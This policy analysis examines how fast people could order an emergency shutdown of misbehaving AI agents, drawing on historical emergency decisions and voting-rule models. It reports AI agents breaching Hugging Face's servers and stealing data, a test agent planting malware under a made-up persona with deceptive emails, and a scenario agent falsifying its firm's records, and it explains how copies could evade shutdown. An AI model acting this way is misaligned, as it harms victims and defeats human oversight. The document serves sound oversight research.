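In theory, a person would have had time to order a shutdown during the weekend incident at Hugging Face. Suppose the alarm had reached the US government at 04:38 on 11 July, when the agents took their first confidential data. In June, officials had needed about a day to decide on the order to Anthropic, and the company took 4 hours and 38 minutes to comply. At the same pace, the agents would have stopped at about 09:15 on 12 July, before they copied the source code but more than ten hours after they took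 control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers. A decision within one hour would also have prevented the server takeover.

This calculation assumes that somebody knew whose agents they were, but attribution took until 20 July, nine days after the breach began. It was by far the slowest step after Hugging Face noticed the attack.

Whoever is running an AI system can easily attribute an incident to it, so the decision to stop it matters more. OpenAI's alert of 19 July is an example. If the company's new 30-minute limit had applied that day and the alert had reached someone immediately, the test runs would have stopped by about 12:35, two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

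The British government's AI Security Institute had a similar case in late July, while testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Across 122 test attempts, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious, which unfolded over 34.5 hours, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, invented a second person to vouch for it, and sent deceptive emails to the project's maintainers. An outsider recognised the malware and warned them publicly, and the attempt failed. The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose and could have ended the run at any time. In such a case, the person supervising the test is best placed to order a shutdown, provided that somebody is monitoring the agents.

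### Weeks of unnoticed activity

When agents misbehave for weeks, detection takes up nearly all the response time, so the speed of the decision hardly matters. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the discovery of 5 July came six days before it. A cabinet or even an international committee could have met in time if someone had told it about the problem.

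Information spread poorly even inside OpenAI. In late May, one team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not realize that the board existed or why it mattered. On 27 June, by contrast, the responders knew which test was responsible, but the on-call staff let it continue.

Somani and colleagues had described this weakness in their 2025 RAND study. Besides the missing thresholds for an emergency response, they found no shared understanding of what counts as a loss of control or which warning signs should cause alarm. They called for protocols that settle in advance who must be told about an incident. The July incident supports their concerns about detection and escalation. OpenAI has since begun to define which model behaviour its staff must escalate and who may pause or restart a test.

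A human authority could do a great deal of good in slow incidents, but it would depend on the developer's monitoring and willingness to report. It would also need help separating real warnings from harmless oddities. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Nobody has published how many alerts like OpenAI's of 27 June are false alarms, so it is hard to tell how unreasonable the decision to carry on looked that day. Stopping would have caused little disruption, however, because pausing an internal test delays a company's research but cuts off no customers. A developer can therefore tolerate many false alarms at that stage. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks already use is far more disruptive.

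## How long have emergency decisions taken in other fields?

Emergency decisions in other fields have taken from a few seconds to eight days. The table compares six cases, each involving a decision-maker similar to one proposed for AI. It leaves out the automatic stops in stock markets and nuclear reactors, which happen without a human decision. The cases show that decisions this fast or slow are possible, but six famous examples can't establish how long such decisions usually take.

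| Decision | Who decided | Time to decide | Did the power already exist? | Had people practised? | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land all aircraft over the US, 2001 | An air traffic manager | 3 minutes after news of the Pentagon crash | Yes, by his account | Smaller versions daily, this one never | Yes, on what he knew |
| Shoot down hijacked aircraft, same day | The vice president, citing the president | Seconds | Yes, the president's | Not for this kind of attack | No: one target had already crashed and another was a medical helicopter |
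| Launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack | The US president | Under 10 minutes available | Yes | Yes, by the military | Never ordered |
| Declare COVID-19 an emergency, 2020 | The head of the World Health Organization, advised by a committee | 8 days | Yes | Yes, in five earlier emergencies | Yes, but probably late |
| Demand that Iraq leave Kuwait, 1990 | The UN Security Council | About half a day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
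| Demand that Russia leave Ukraine, 2022 | The UN Security Council | About a day, ending in a veto | Yes | Yes | No decision |

### One official: the air traffic manager

On 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney was working his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Command Center, which oversees air traffic across the United States. By 9:03 a.m., two hijacked airliners had hit the World Trade Center. A Command Center manager asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted to stop all take-offs nationwide. Executives were still discussing the idea at 9:25, when the Command Center ordered the stop itself, according to *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a reconstruction of the morning by 9/11 Commission staff.

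On September 11, 2001, the FAA's Command Center learned from television at 9:42 a.m. that a plane had struck the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, the center's national operations manager, then ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy administrator, told the 9/11 Commission (2004) that the order came at 9:45. By those times, Sliney took about three minutes to give the order.

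More than 4,500 aircraft then had to land, and they did so at a rate of roughly one every two seconds. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), an account drawn from FAA records, says the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m., two and a half hours after the order. The aviation publication AIN (2007) cites field reports that put the last landings in the continental United States as late as 2:07 p.m.

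The decision took longer than the three minutes suggest. The Command Center first heard of a hijacking at 8:28, which was 77 minutes before the landing order. For much of that time, its staff did not know they were dealing with a coordinated attack.

The government's early accounts credited more senior people. The Transportation Department said that its secretary, Norman Mineta, had ordered all airborne traffic to land at 9:25. In AIN's timeline, the FAA's administrator, Jane Garvey, ordered the nationwide stop on take-offs a minute later. Senator Slade Gorton, a member of the commission, suggested to Sliney that the decisions "at one level at least weren't yours to make". Sliney replied that he believed he had the authority, and Belger agreed. Neither man described any later request for approval. The proposal to "get permission later" that morning came from an Air Force general, Larry Arnold,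 and concerned launching fighters.

Sliney could act quickly partly because FAA staff stopped take-offs somewhere almost every day. The centres in Boston and New York had already stopped them that morning, and he called the national order "a natural extension" of those orders. The landing order was new, but the supervisors and specialists around him had suggested it, and controllers already knew how to land planes.

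The government also had a formal plan for clearing the sky, but it was meant for an attack by Soviet bombers. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001) reported that FAA officials probably did not know about the plan and that there was no public record of a field test since 1962. General Ralph Eberhart, who ran the joint US-Canadian air defence command, NORAD, had the power to use it against an external threat. But the plan called for turning off the navigation aids that airliners needed to land safely, and it would have handed thousands of aircraft to a military that could not keep them apart. Eberhart had his staff rewrite the plan and put it into effect at about 11 a.m., more than an hour after Sliney's order. A shutdown plan for AI could fail in the same way if it was written for a different emergency from the one that occurs.

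Sliney's order came too late to stop any of the four hijackings, the last of which had begun at 9:28. It was still sensible, since nobody knew how many more planes were at risk and landing planes unnecessarily would mostly have delayed passengers.

The comparison with AI is weak because an AI system might not obey as the pilots did. Nearly all of the 4,500 pilots wanted to land, controllers could see them on radar, and any plane that stayed up would eventually run out of fuel. A copied AI system might hide, and could keep running for as long as someone's computer had power. The hijacked planes are a closer comparison, because the hijackers on three of them turned off the transponder, the device that identifies a plane to controllers. One of those planes flew towards Washington undetected for 36 minutes.

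### An order that did not reach the pilots

The same morning shows that a quick decision can achieve little. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Vice President Dick Cheney that a hijacked plane was 80 miles from Washington and asked for authority to attack it. The 9/11 Commission's staff wrote that Cheney agreed "in about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing". He said he was relying on an earlier conversation with President George W. Bush.

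The plane, United 93, had crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. The air defence sector learned of the authorisation from a chat message at 10:31. Its officers did not pass the order on to the pilots over Washington and New York because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. Cheney believed that the pilots had the order and told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld so at 10:39. Rumsfeld was not in the chain of command when the order first went out because he had gone to help with the rescue at the Pentagon.

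At about 10:30, Cheney authorised an attack on another aircraft, supposedly five to ten miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. If the order had reached pilots as quickly as he gave it, they might have shot down the wrong aircraft. Eberhart told the commission that his officers feared such a mistake as much as failing to stop a hijacked plane.

An AI shutdown is easier to reverse than a missile launch, so the people operating the switch would have less reason to hesitate. But they could still receive an order they had never rehearsed, from someone who did not normally give them orders. They would have to work out whether it was genuine and exactly what it required.

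### One leader: nuclear launch

The US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is the closest parallel to letting one person order an emergency shutdown. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this authority to a policy the National Security Council adopted in 1948. Military advisers may give their opinion but must then transmit and carry out the president's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

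A long-range missile launched from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a president who wanted to launch US missiles before it hit them would have to act sooner. After subtracting the time needed to detect the attack and transmit an order, analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

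An earlier briefing from the Congressional Research Service (2021) quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, as saying that the war room would carry out a nuclear launch order "in a minute or so". Land-based missiles would fire within two minutes and submarine missiles within 15. Nobody could reverse the order. "There is no time for debate" in such a case, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said in an opening statement at a hearing (2017).

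This arrangement has faced several false alarms, and three show what kept them from becoming launches.

- **9 November 1979.** US warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack, because data from a simulated attack had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.
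- **3 June 1980.** A faulty computer chip put false numbers of incoming missiles on US screens. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the satellites and radars again showed nothing. The fault recurred three days later.
- **26 September 1983.** Soviet satellites reported one American missile and then four more, after mistaking sunlight on clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he had not been sure, but that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles.

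None of these alarms reached a leader for a decision. In one of the American cases, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, said he was about to phone Carter when he heard that the other warning systems had detected nothing. The three alarms are therefore little evidence of how well a leader would use the ten minutes. People lower down caught the errors because they had a second source of information and were willing to doubt the first.

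An AI shutdown authority would often lack that second source. In the July intrusion into Hugging Face, for example, most of what is known about OpenAI's early warnings comes from OpenAI. An official who received an alarm from one company's monitoring would need some independent way to check it within minutes.

However, launching nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm could kill millions of people, and nobody could undo it, whereas waiting would do no harm. A mistaken AI shutdown can do serious damage, but the operator can usually restart the model. Anthropic's models came back 18 days after the June order. An AI authority can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than a president should need before a launch.

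### An expert committee: the WHO in January 2020

When a disease threatens to spread between countries, the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international public health emergency. A committee of experts advises the WHO's Director-General, who decides. In January 2020 the committee considered the new coronavirus then spreading in Wuhan, China.

The WHO's emergency committee on the new coronavirus met by teleconference for four and a half hours on 22 January 2020 and a little over three hours the next day (WHO, 2020). Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020) reported that the chair, Didier Houssin, said half the members wanted to declare an emergency. Several others thought it was too early, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice. The committee advised against a declaration and offered to meet again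 in about ten days.

The committee met again on 30 January, after confirmed cases in China had risen almost fourteenfold in a week, from 557 to 7,711. Some of that rise may have come from wider testing. Another 83 cases had been confirmed in 18 other countries, according to the WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). This time the committee agreed after five hours, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency.

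The three sessions lasted less than 13 hours in total, so most of the eight days passed between meetings. According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, an independent panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The panel had hindsight, but half the committee had reached the same view at the time.

Tedros could have declared the emergency despite the split, as he did for mpox in July 2022, when more members of the mpox committee opposed a declaration than supported one. A single person with the final say can break a deadlock, but only if willing to overrule the experts.

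A declaration is a warning and does not order governments to do anything. The panel found that many governments took minimal action after it (UN News, *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response*, 2021). The panel called February 2020 "a lost month" (quoted in Cyprus Mail, *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics*, 2021). The time governments lost after the declaration was therefore several times longer than the committee's delay.

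The committee's objection to a binary choice also applies to AI. Members disagreed about whether the situation was a full emergency but agreed that it was urgent, and they asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. If an AI authority could order graduated measures, a divided panel might agree to slow a model down while still debating whether to shut it off.

The WHO still uses such committees, and one met in November 2026 about Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (WHO, 2026). The procedure suits outbreaks that last for months. The July agents were inside Hugging Face for less than 58 hours, so a process as slow as the one in 2020 would have ended more than five days after they left. An outbreak also differs from an AI incident because no operator can end it by switching something off. Even after an immediate declaration, each government would still have had to find and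 isolate its own cases.

### An international council: Kuwait and Ukraine

The UN Security Council passed Resolution 660 about half a day after Iraqi forces invaded Kuwait in the early hours of 2 August 1990. The resolution condemned the invasion and demanded an immediate withdrawal. The Council has 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones can veto a substantive decision. Fourteen members voted in favour, and Yemen did not take part.

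Diplomats could act that quickly because the UN Charter requires every Council member to keep a representative at headquarters at all times. They also had little to investigate, since Iraq's army had openly crossed a border. No permanent member wanted to protect Iraq, and the Cold War was ending.

Iraq did not comply with the Security Council's demand, made on the first day of the invasion, that it withdraw from Kuwait. The Council imposed sanctions on 6 August 1990 and authorised force on 29 November. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in late February 1991, almost seven months after the demand.

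Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022, was just as visible. The Council voted the next day on a draft resolution demanding that Russia withdraw. Eleven members supported it and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it. Two days later the Council used a procedural vote, which no member can veto, to call an emergency session of the UN General Assembly. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand a withdrawal, but its resolution was not binding.

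The Council took a day or less in both cases. If an international body had moved as fast as the Council did over Kuwait, it could have ordered the July agents stopped about six hours before they took control of Hugging Face's servers. But at that point nobody knew that OpenAI was running the agents, whereas the Council knew that Iraq had invaded Kuwait. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, could also veto a Council order.

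### What made the fast decisions fast

The clarity of the evidence may explain some of the differences that group size does not. Fourteen governments on the Council took half a day to agree about Kuwait, where the invasion was obvious, while a panel of health experts took eight days over the coronavirus, a new disease on which they had incomplete data. Sliney, too, gave his most drastic order only after the Pentagon was burning on television. These cases are too few to separate the effect of clear evidence from that of other differences, but the pattern is discouraging for AI, where warning signs can be ambiguous. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, for example, looked harmless enough for on-call staff to let the test continue.

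The quickest decision-makers were also already at work when the alarm came, or had staff who could reach them at once. Sliney, for example, did not have to be talked into attending a meeting, and he could give pilots orders without persuading them. By contrast, the US government's decision in June 2026 took about a day, part of which it spent arguing with Anthropic.

He was also sure of his authority, which helped. In 2004, almost three years after the attacks, he was less sure. He was managing air traffic around New York when an unidentified aircraft approached the city at 300 knots, or about five nautical miles a minute. NORAD asked whether he was requesting military intervention, and he did not know whether he was allowed to. He spent several minutes on a conference line finding out. By the time officials confirmed that he had the authority, the aircraft had passed Manhattan. It was on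 a harmless photography flight.

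## How does the number of people who must agree change speed and error?

In a group of fixed size, each extra approval required for a shutdown order makes the decision slower, a needless shutdown less likely and a missed emergency more likely. Real cases differ in too many other ways to show how large these effects are, but a small model can isolate them. The model below is the author's own and uses invented numbers, so the comparisons between rules matter more than the exact results.

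In this model, five officials receive the same alarm about an AI system, and each decides alone whether to vote for a shutdown. Depending on the rule, a shutdown requires a yes from any one of them, a majority of three, or all five. A further case, for comparison, gives the power to a single official. The model covers only the time taken to decide, so detection, attribution and the other parts of the response would add to the total.

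### How long the answers take

Suppose an official takes 20 minutes on average to answer, and the times follow an exponential distribution. Most answers then come sooner than the average, and a few come much later. An official who hasn't answered yet will also need another 20 minutes on average, however long the others have already waited.

While all five are still thinking, answers arrive five times as fast as they would from one person, so the first comes after 4 minutes on average. Four people are then left, and the next answer takes another 5 minutes. In general, if *n* members answer independently with a mean time of τ, and everyone who answers says yes, the expected wait for *k* answers is:

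τ × [1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/(n−k+1)]

With five officials, this gives 4 minutes for the first answer, 15.7 minutes for three and 45.7 minutes for all five. The wait for the last official makes up 20 minutes of that total. A majority is a little quicker than a single official, who takes 20 minutes, because it doesn't have to wait for the two slowest officials.

A bigger committee isn't necessarily slower when a majority is enough. In a group of 25, the thirteenth answer arrives after about 14 minutes, slightly sooner than the third answer in a group of five. Unanimity among the 25 takes 76 minutes.

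These figures assume that everyone receives the alarm at once. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) contrasts a committee, whose members judge a proposal at the same time, with a hierarchy, where each level sees it only after the level below approves it. The hierarchy is the slowest arrangement. Five officials considering the alarm one after another would take 100 minutes on average, more than twice as long as five working in parallel.

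Consultation can add a similar delay even when the people consulted have no vote. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult two other senior officials. In the model, if the Secretary waits for both replies before starting to decide, the replies take 30 minutes and the decision takes another 20.

### What the wait costs

If the harm doubles every *d* minutes, waiting *T* minutes multiplies it by 2^(T/d). The table compares harm that doubles every half hour with harm that doubles every five minutes.

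| Who must say yes | Average wait | Harm multiplied by, if it doubles every 30 minutes | Harm multiplied by, if it doubles every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 4 minutes | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Three of five | 15.7 minutes | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| A single official | 20 minutes | 1.6 | 16 |
| All five | 45.7 minutes | 2.9 | 562 |

Unanimity takes 30 minutes longer than a majority. In the slower emergency, the harm doubles once in that time, which a government might accept in return for greater certainty. In the faster one, it doubles six times, leaving 64 times as much harm. At the Slammer worm's initial speed, the harm would double 28 times during even the four-minute wait, so no agreement rule would be quick enough.

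The table understates the danger because it uses the average wait. When harm grows exponentially, a wait ten minutes longer than average adds more harm than a wait ten minutes shorter saves. If harm doubled every five minutes, the average harm across many emergencies under majority rule would be about 96 times the starting level, not 8.8 times. For a single official or a unanimous group, the average in the model is infinite because the rare, very long waits do so much harm. Real harm would stop growing at some point, but limiting how long officials have to answer could still matter more than shortening the average wait.

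### How often the group gets it wrong

So far, every official has approved the shutdown. Now suppose that each official approves a shutdown in 10% of false alarms and refuses a shutdown in 20% of real emergencies, and that they make these mistakes independently.

If any one of the five can order a shutdown, the group avoids a false order only when all five correctly refuse. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the group issues a false order in 41% of groundless alarms. It misses a real emergency only if all five wrongly refuse, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03%.

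If all five officials must agree, they approve a shutdown over a groundless alarm only 0.001% of the time (0.1⁵). But all five recognise a real emergency only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the group misses the other 67%.

A majority vote is wrong when three, four or five of the five members are wrong, so the calculation adds the probabilities of those cases. The probability that three particular members are wrong about a groundless alarm and the other two are right is 0.1³ × 0.9². There are ten ways to choose the three, which gives 0.81%. Adding the cases of four and five wrong votes brings the total to 0.86%. The same method gives 5.8% for missed emergencies.

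How often an order is justified depends on both these percentages and how common real emergencies are. Suppose that out of 10,000 alarms, 100 are real and 9,900 are groundless. A single official stops 80 of the real emergencies but also issues 990 false orders, so only about 7% of the 1,070 orders are justified. A majority stops 94 real emergencies and issues 85 false orders, so about 53% of its 179 orders are justified.

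| Who must say yes | False orders, as a share of groundless alarms | Missed emergencies, as a share of real ones | Orders that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.03% | 2% |
| A single official | 10% | 20% | 7% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 5.8% | 53% |
| All five | 0.001% | 67% | 99.7% |

The majority makes fewer errors of both kinds than the single official. But it loses its small speed advantage once members can disagree, because when some wrongly refuse, the group has to wait for slower members to give the third yes. In real emergencies that a majority recognises, the order comes after about 23 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the single official.

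The share of the majority's orders that would be justified depends heavily on how many alarms are real. It would be 92% if one in ten alarms were real, but only 10% if one in 1,000 were. Nobody knows the true proportion of real alarms for AI, and it would change with the quality of the monitoring.

### How sure should an authority be before it acts?

A rule under which nearly half the orders are mistaken may sound unacceptable, but it can still be the right one. Let *p* be the probability that an emergency is real, *C* the cost of a needless stop and *L* the net loss that a needed stop prevents. Ordering a stop has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the stop may be needless. Holding back has an expected cost of p × L. Ordering the stop is therefore better when:

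p > C / (C + L)

If a needed stop prevents a loss (*L*) ten times the cost of a needless one (*C*), the authority should act once the probability that a stop is needed exceeds 9%. If *L* is 100 times *C*, a probability of 1% is enough. By the same reasoning, the single official's orders are worth giving on balance when *L* is more than about 12 times *C*, even though 93% of them are false.

In medicine, the threshold model applies the same rule to deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *C* gives the formula above. They also note that few doctors use the model, partly because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones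 doctors apply in practice. Officials might find a 1% threshold equally hard to accept.

*L* has to be a net figure because even a justified stop does harm. A worked example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a loss of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected and treated one, and 5 to an unneeded intervention. Treatment therefore prevents a net loss of 80 (95 − 15), and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. An AI shutdown likewise harms the hospitals and banks that lose a service, whether or not the emergency is real.

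An authority can also look for more evidence before it decides. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and order a test if it is in between. The range in which testing makes sense would be narrower in a fast AI incident, because the harm grows while the authority waits for the result.

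Graduated measures may work better in that middle range. Suppose a full stop prevents a loss of ten times *C*, and slowing the model costs a tenth as much as stopping it but prevents half the loss. The threshold is then about 2% for slowing the model and 9% for a full stop.

The formula requires estimates of *C* and *L*, and nobody has measured either for a frontier model. It is still useful with rough estimates because it shows which disagreements would change the decision. If one official estimates *L* at 200 times *C* and another at 500 times *C*, both would order a stop at a probability of 1%, so they need not settle their difference first.

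### Choosing the number of votes

The number of votes a group should require also depends on how likely an emergency must be to justify a shutdown. If one alarm in 100 is real, three yes votes out of five imply a 20% chance of a real emergency. Two yes votes imply a 0.7% chance, and one implies 0.02%.

If delay is ignored, a majority (three votes out of five) is the best rule when *L* is about 4 to 141 times *C*. Two votes out of five is best when *L* is about 141 to 5,000 times *C*, and letting any one member order a shutdown is best only above that. An authority that feared a catastrophe could therefore reasonably require fewer votes than a majority.

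In this model, requiring two of five officials to agree is also faster and more accurate than relying on one. The group orders a shutdown in 8% of groundless alarms, compared with 10% for a single official, and misses 0.7% of real emergencies, compared with 20%. In real emergencies, it orders a shutdown after about 13 minutes, 7 minutes sooner than the single official. This advantage depends on the officials judging independently.

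Sah and Stiglitz studied the general problem for companies choosing projects, where the two errors are rejecting a good project and accepting a bad one. They proved that majority rule is best in the special case where members make both errors equally often and a random project would break even on average. Bigger groups should require more votes, but the number required should rise by less than the number of members added.

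### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for majority voting comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. If the members are equally competent, err independently and are each more likely than not to be right, then the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right, with the probability approaching 100%. If each member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time in a group of five and 99.96% of the time in a group of 25.

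Condorcet gave each member a single probability of being right, but an official can be good at recognising real emergencies and bad at dismissing groundless alarms, or the reverse. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* extends the theorem to both kinds of error. It shows that a large group can nearly eliminate both if the required share of votes is above the rate at which members approve groundless alarms and below the rate at which they approve real ones. In the example, any requirement between 10% and 80% would work.

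Unanimity is outside that range, so adding members makes it worse. A group of 25 that needed everyone's approval would miss 99.6% of real emergencies. If any one of the 25 could order a stop, the group would issue false orders in 93% of groundless alarms. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how, when several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, acting on their own judgement, someone takes it more often than is best.

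### When everyone reads the same false report

All these results rely on officials making mistakes independently, which is the least realistic assumption in the model. Five officials would probably read the same alarm from the same company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't make their mistakes independent. People who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading evidence.

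Suppose that one groundless alarm in 20 comes with a report so convincing that all five officials believe it. On the other groundless alarms, they err independently and slightly less often than before, so each still wrongly approves 10% of groundless alarms overall. False orders now follow 5.1% of groundless alarms under majority rule, up from 0.9%, and 5% under unanimity, up from almost none.

A majority order is then justified only 16% of the time, down from 53%. A unanimous order is justified 6% of the time, down from 99.7%, which makes it slightly less trustworthy than an order from the original single official. This is because all five officials always vote for shutdown when they see the convincing false report, but do so in only a third of real emergencies.

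Shared errors can also hide real emergencies. If any one of the five officials could order a stop, and each independently missed 20% of emergencies, all five would miss only 0.03% of them. If an adversarial system deceived all five with false monitoring data in 10% of emergencies, they would all miss 10%, even if each official's overall miss rate were still 20%. Adding a sixth official who looked at the same data would not help.

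*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured how often AI models make mistakes together. The study collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether claims, mathematical solutions and computer programs were correct. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means complete dependence, models from different families averaged about 0.6. Repeated answers from the same model had a median of 1.00, so a majority of three was barely better than a single answer.

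Their simplest model also gives the error that remains however many members a majority has:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here *p* is each member's accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.6, a majority vote would be wrong about 14% of the time even in an infinitely large group, compared with 20% for one member. If the errors were independent, a majority vote in such a group would never be wrong.

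The figures come from AI models answering test questions, so they can't be applied to ministers. They are more directly relevant to monitoring, because companies such as Hugging Face already use language models to sort alarms. An authority that asked several copies of one model to confirm an alarm would gain very little protection.

An older experiment with people, reported in Blinder and Morgan's *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000), supports the same conclusion. In it, 100 students, mostly at Princeton, guessed whether a computerised urn had switched to mostly red or mostly blue balls. They could draw up to 40 balls before answering but lost a point for each draw after the switch. Students were right 84.3% of the time when playing alone and 89.3% of the time in groups of five that saw the same draws and could talk freely.

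If five students had each been right 84.3% of the time and had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 97% of the time. The groups achieved well under half of that improvement. Because all five students saw the same balls drawn, an unlucky run could mislead them all.

Independent evidence can help more than additional voters. In the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers avoided disaster by checking separate satellites and radars. A larger group looking at the faulty screens might have done no better.

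### How engineers handle the same problem

Engineers face a similar choice when they design automatic shutdowns for industrial plants. They write the agreement rule as a ratio, so that "2oo3" means that two out of three sensors must detect a problem before the plant shuts down, as Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains. Applied to the officials in the example, the common arrangements would give these results:

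| Arrangement | False orders | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo2: either of two | 19% | 4% |
| 2oo2: both of two | 1% | 36% |
| 2oo3: two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |

General Electric's nuclear reactors typically use a more elaborate rule. Two separate systems must both signal a shutdown, but either of two sensor channels is enough to trigger each system. If two agencies each had two officials on duty and followed this rule, neither agency could order a shutdown alone or would depend on a particular official. They would issue false orders in 3.6% of groundless alarms and miss 7.8% of real emergencies. If everyone agreed, the average wait would be 15 minutes.

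Kenexis classes a needless shutdown as a "safe" failure and a failure to shut down as a "dangerous" one. Those labels make sense for many plants, but a shutdown can also hurt people. Perez points out that stopping even an escalator without cause can injure its riders. An AI authority that treated every needless shutdown as safe would underestimate *C* and set its threshold for acting too low.

Engineers also allow for one fault disabling every sensor. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) does this with a common-cause factor, the probability that when one channel fails, all the other working channels fail too. Engineers can estimate such factors from experience. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System* drew on a review of about 15,000 events and counted common-cause failures separately from independent ones. No comparable record exists for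 AI alarms, so an authority would have to guess how often its members would be wrong at the same time.

### Officials who don't behave like sensors

The voting rule itself can also change how people vote. Under unanimity, an official's vote makes a difference only if the other four have approved. In the model, an official who thinks the alarm is groundless, but supposes that the other four have approved, should conclude that there is a 90% chance of a real emergency, so it may be sensible to approve too. If everyone reasons this way, unanimity loses much of its protection against false orders. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021), citing earlier work, says that unanimity is often worse than majority voting on both kinds of error.

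Discussion would change the results too. Blinder and Morgan expected groups to decide more slowly than individuals, and unanimous groups to be slower than majorities. They found no significant difference in either case, but they measured speed by the number of balls drawn before deciding, not by time. Their result suggests that groups don't need more evidence than individuals, but it doesn't show how many minutes groups would spend discussing that evidence.

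Some officials may not answer. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being unreachable, all five members of a group would be available only 59% of the time, but at least three would be available 99% of the time. A single official without a deputy would be missing for one alarm in ten, and the system would keep running until somebody found a replacement.

Finally, the model is based on the assumption that people respond just as quickly when others could act instead. That may be wrong, as the riders who walked past the escalator's stop button near Boston show. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes letting any worried staff member trigger a first halt, with more senior approval for longer pauses, but having a single named contact carry out the request. Naming one person removes the temptation to leave the job to someone else, but that person must be reachable.

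## Would an order stop the machines, and what else would it stop?

An order would probably stop a hosted model if the developer obeyed it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It might not stop a copy running on machines the developer does not control. Measures that could stop such a copy would often cut off other people's computers too.

### Six rungs of a ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible measures as a ladder that starts with monitoring the system and ends with cutting off its electricity. They put electricity last because it is the least precise and most costly measure. The table lists their six rungs, and its last column is an inference from what each switch operator controls.

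| Rung | Switch operator | Why it may fail | What else it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough | Nothing |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and cancelled credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system holds passwords or accounts that no human knows about | Legitimate work done through the same accounts |
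| 3. Model shutdown | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control | Every service built on the model |
| 4. Facility shutdown | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its own systems | Other customers' computers in the building |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre operator | One missed connection keeps the system online, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested | Other traffic on the same connections |
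| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad | Anything in the building without backup power |

Their main scenario shows how an order could fail on one rung after another. In it, the mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it and runs it as an agent on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments from them. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false records.

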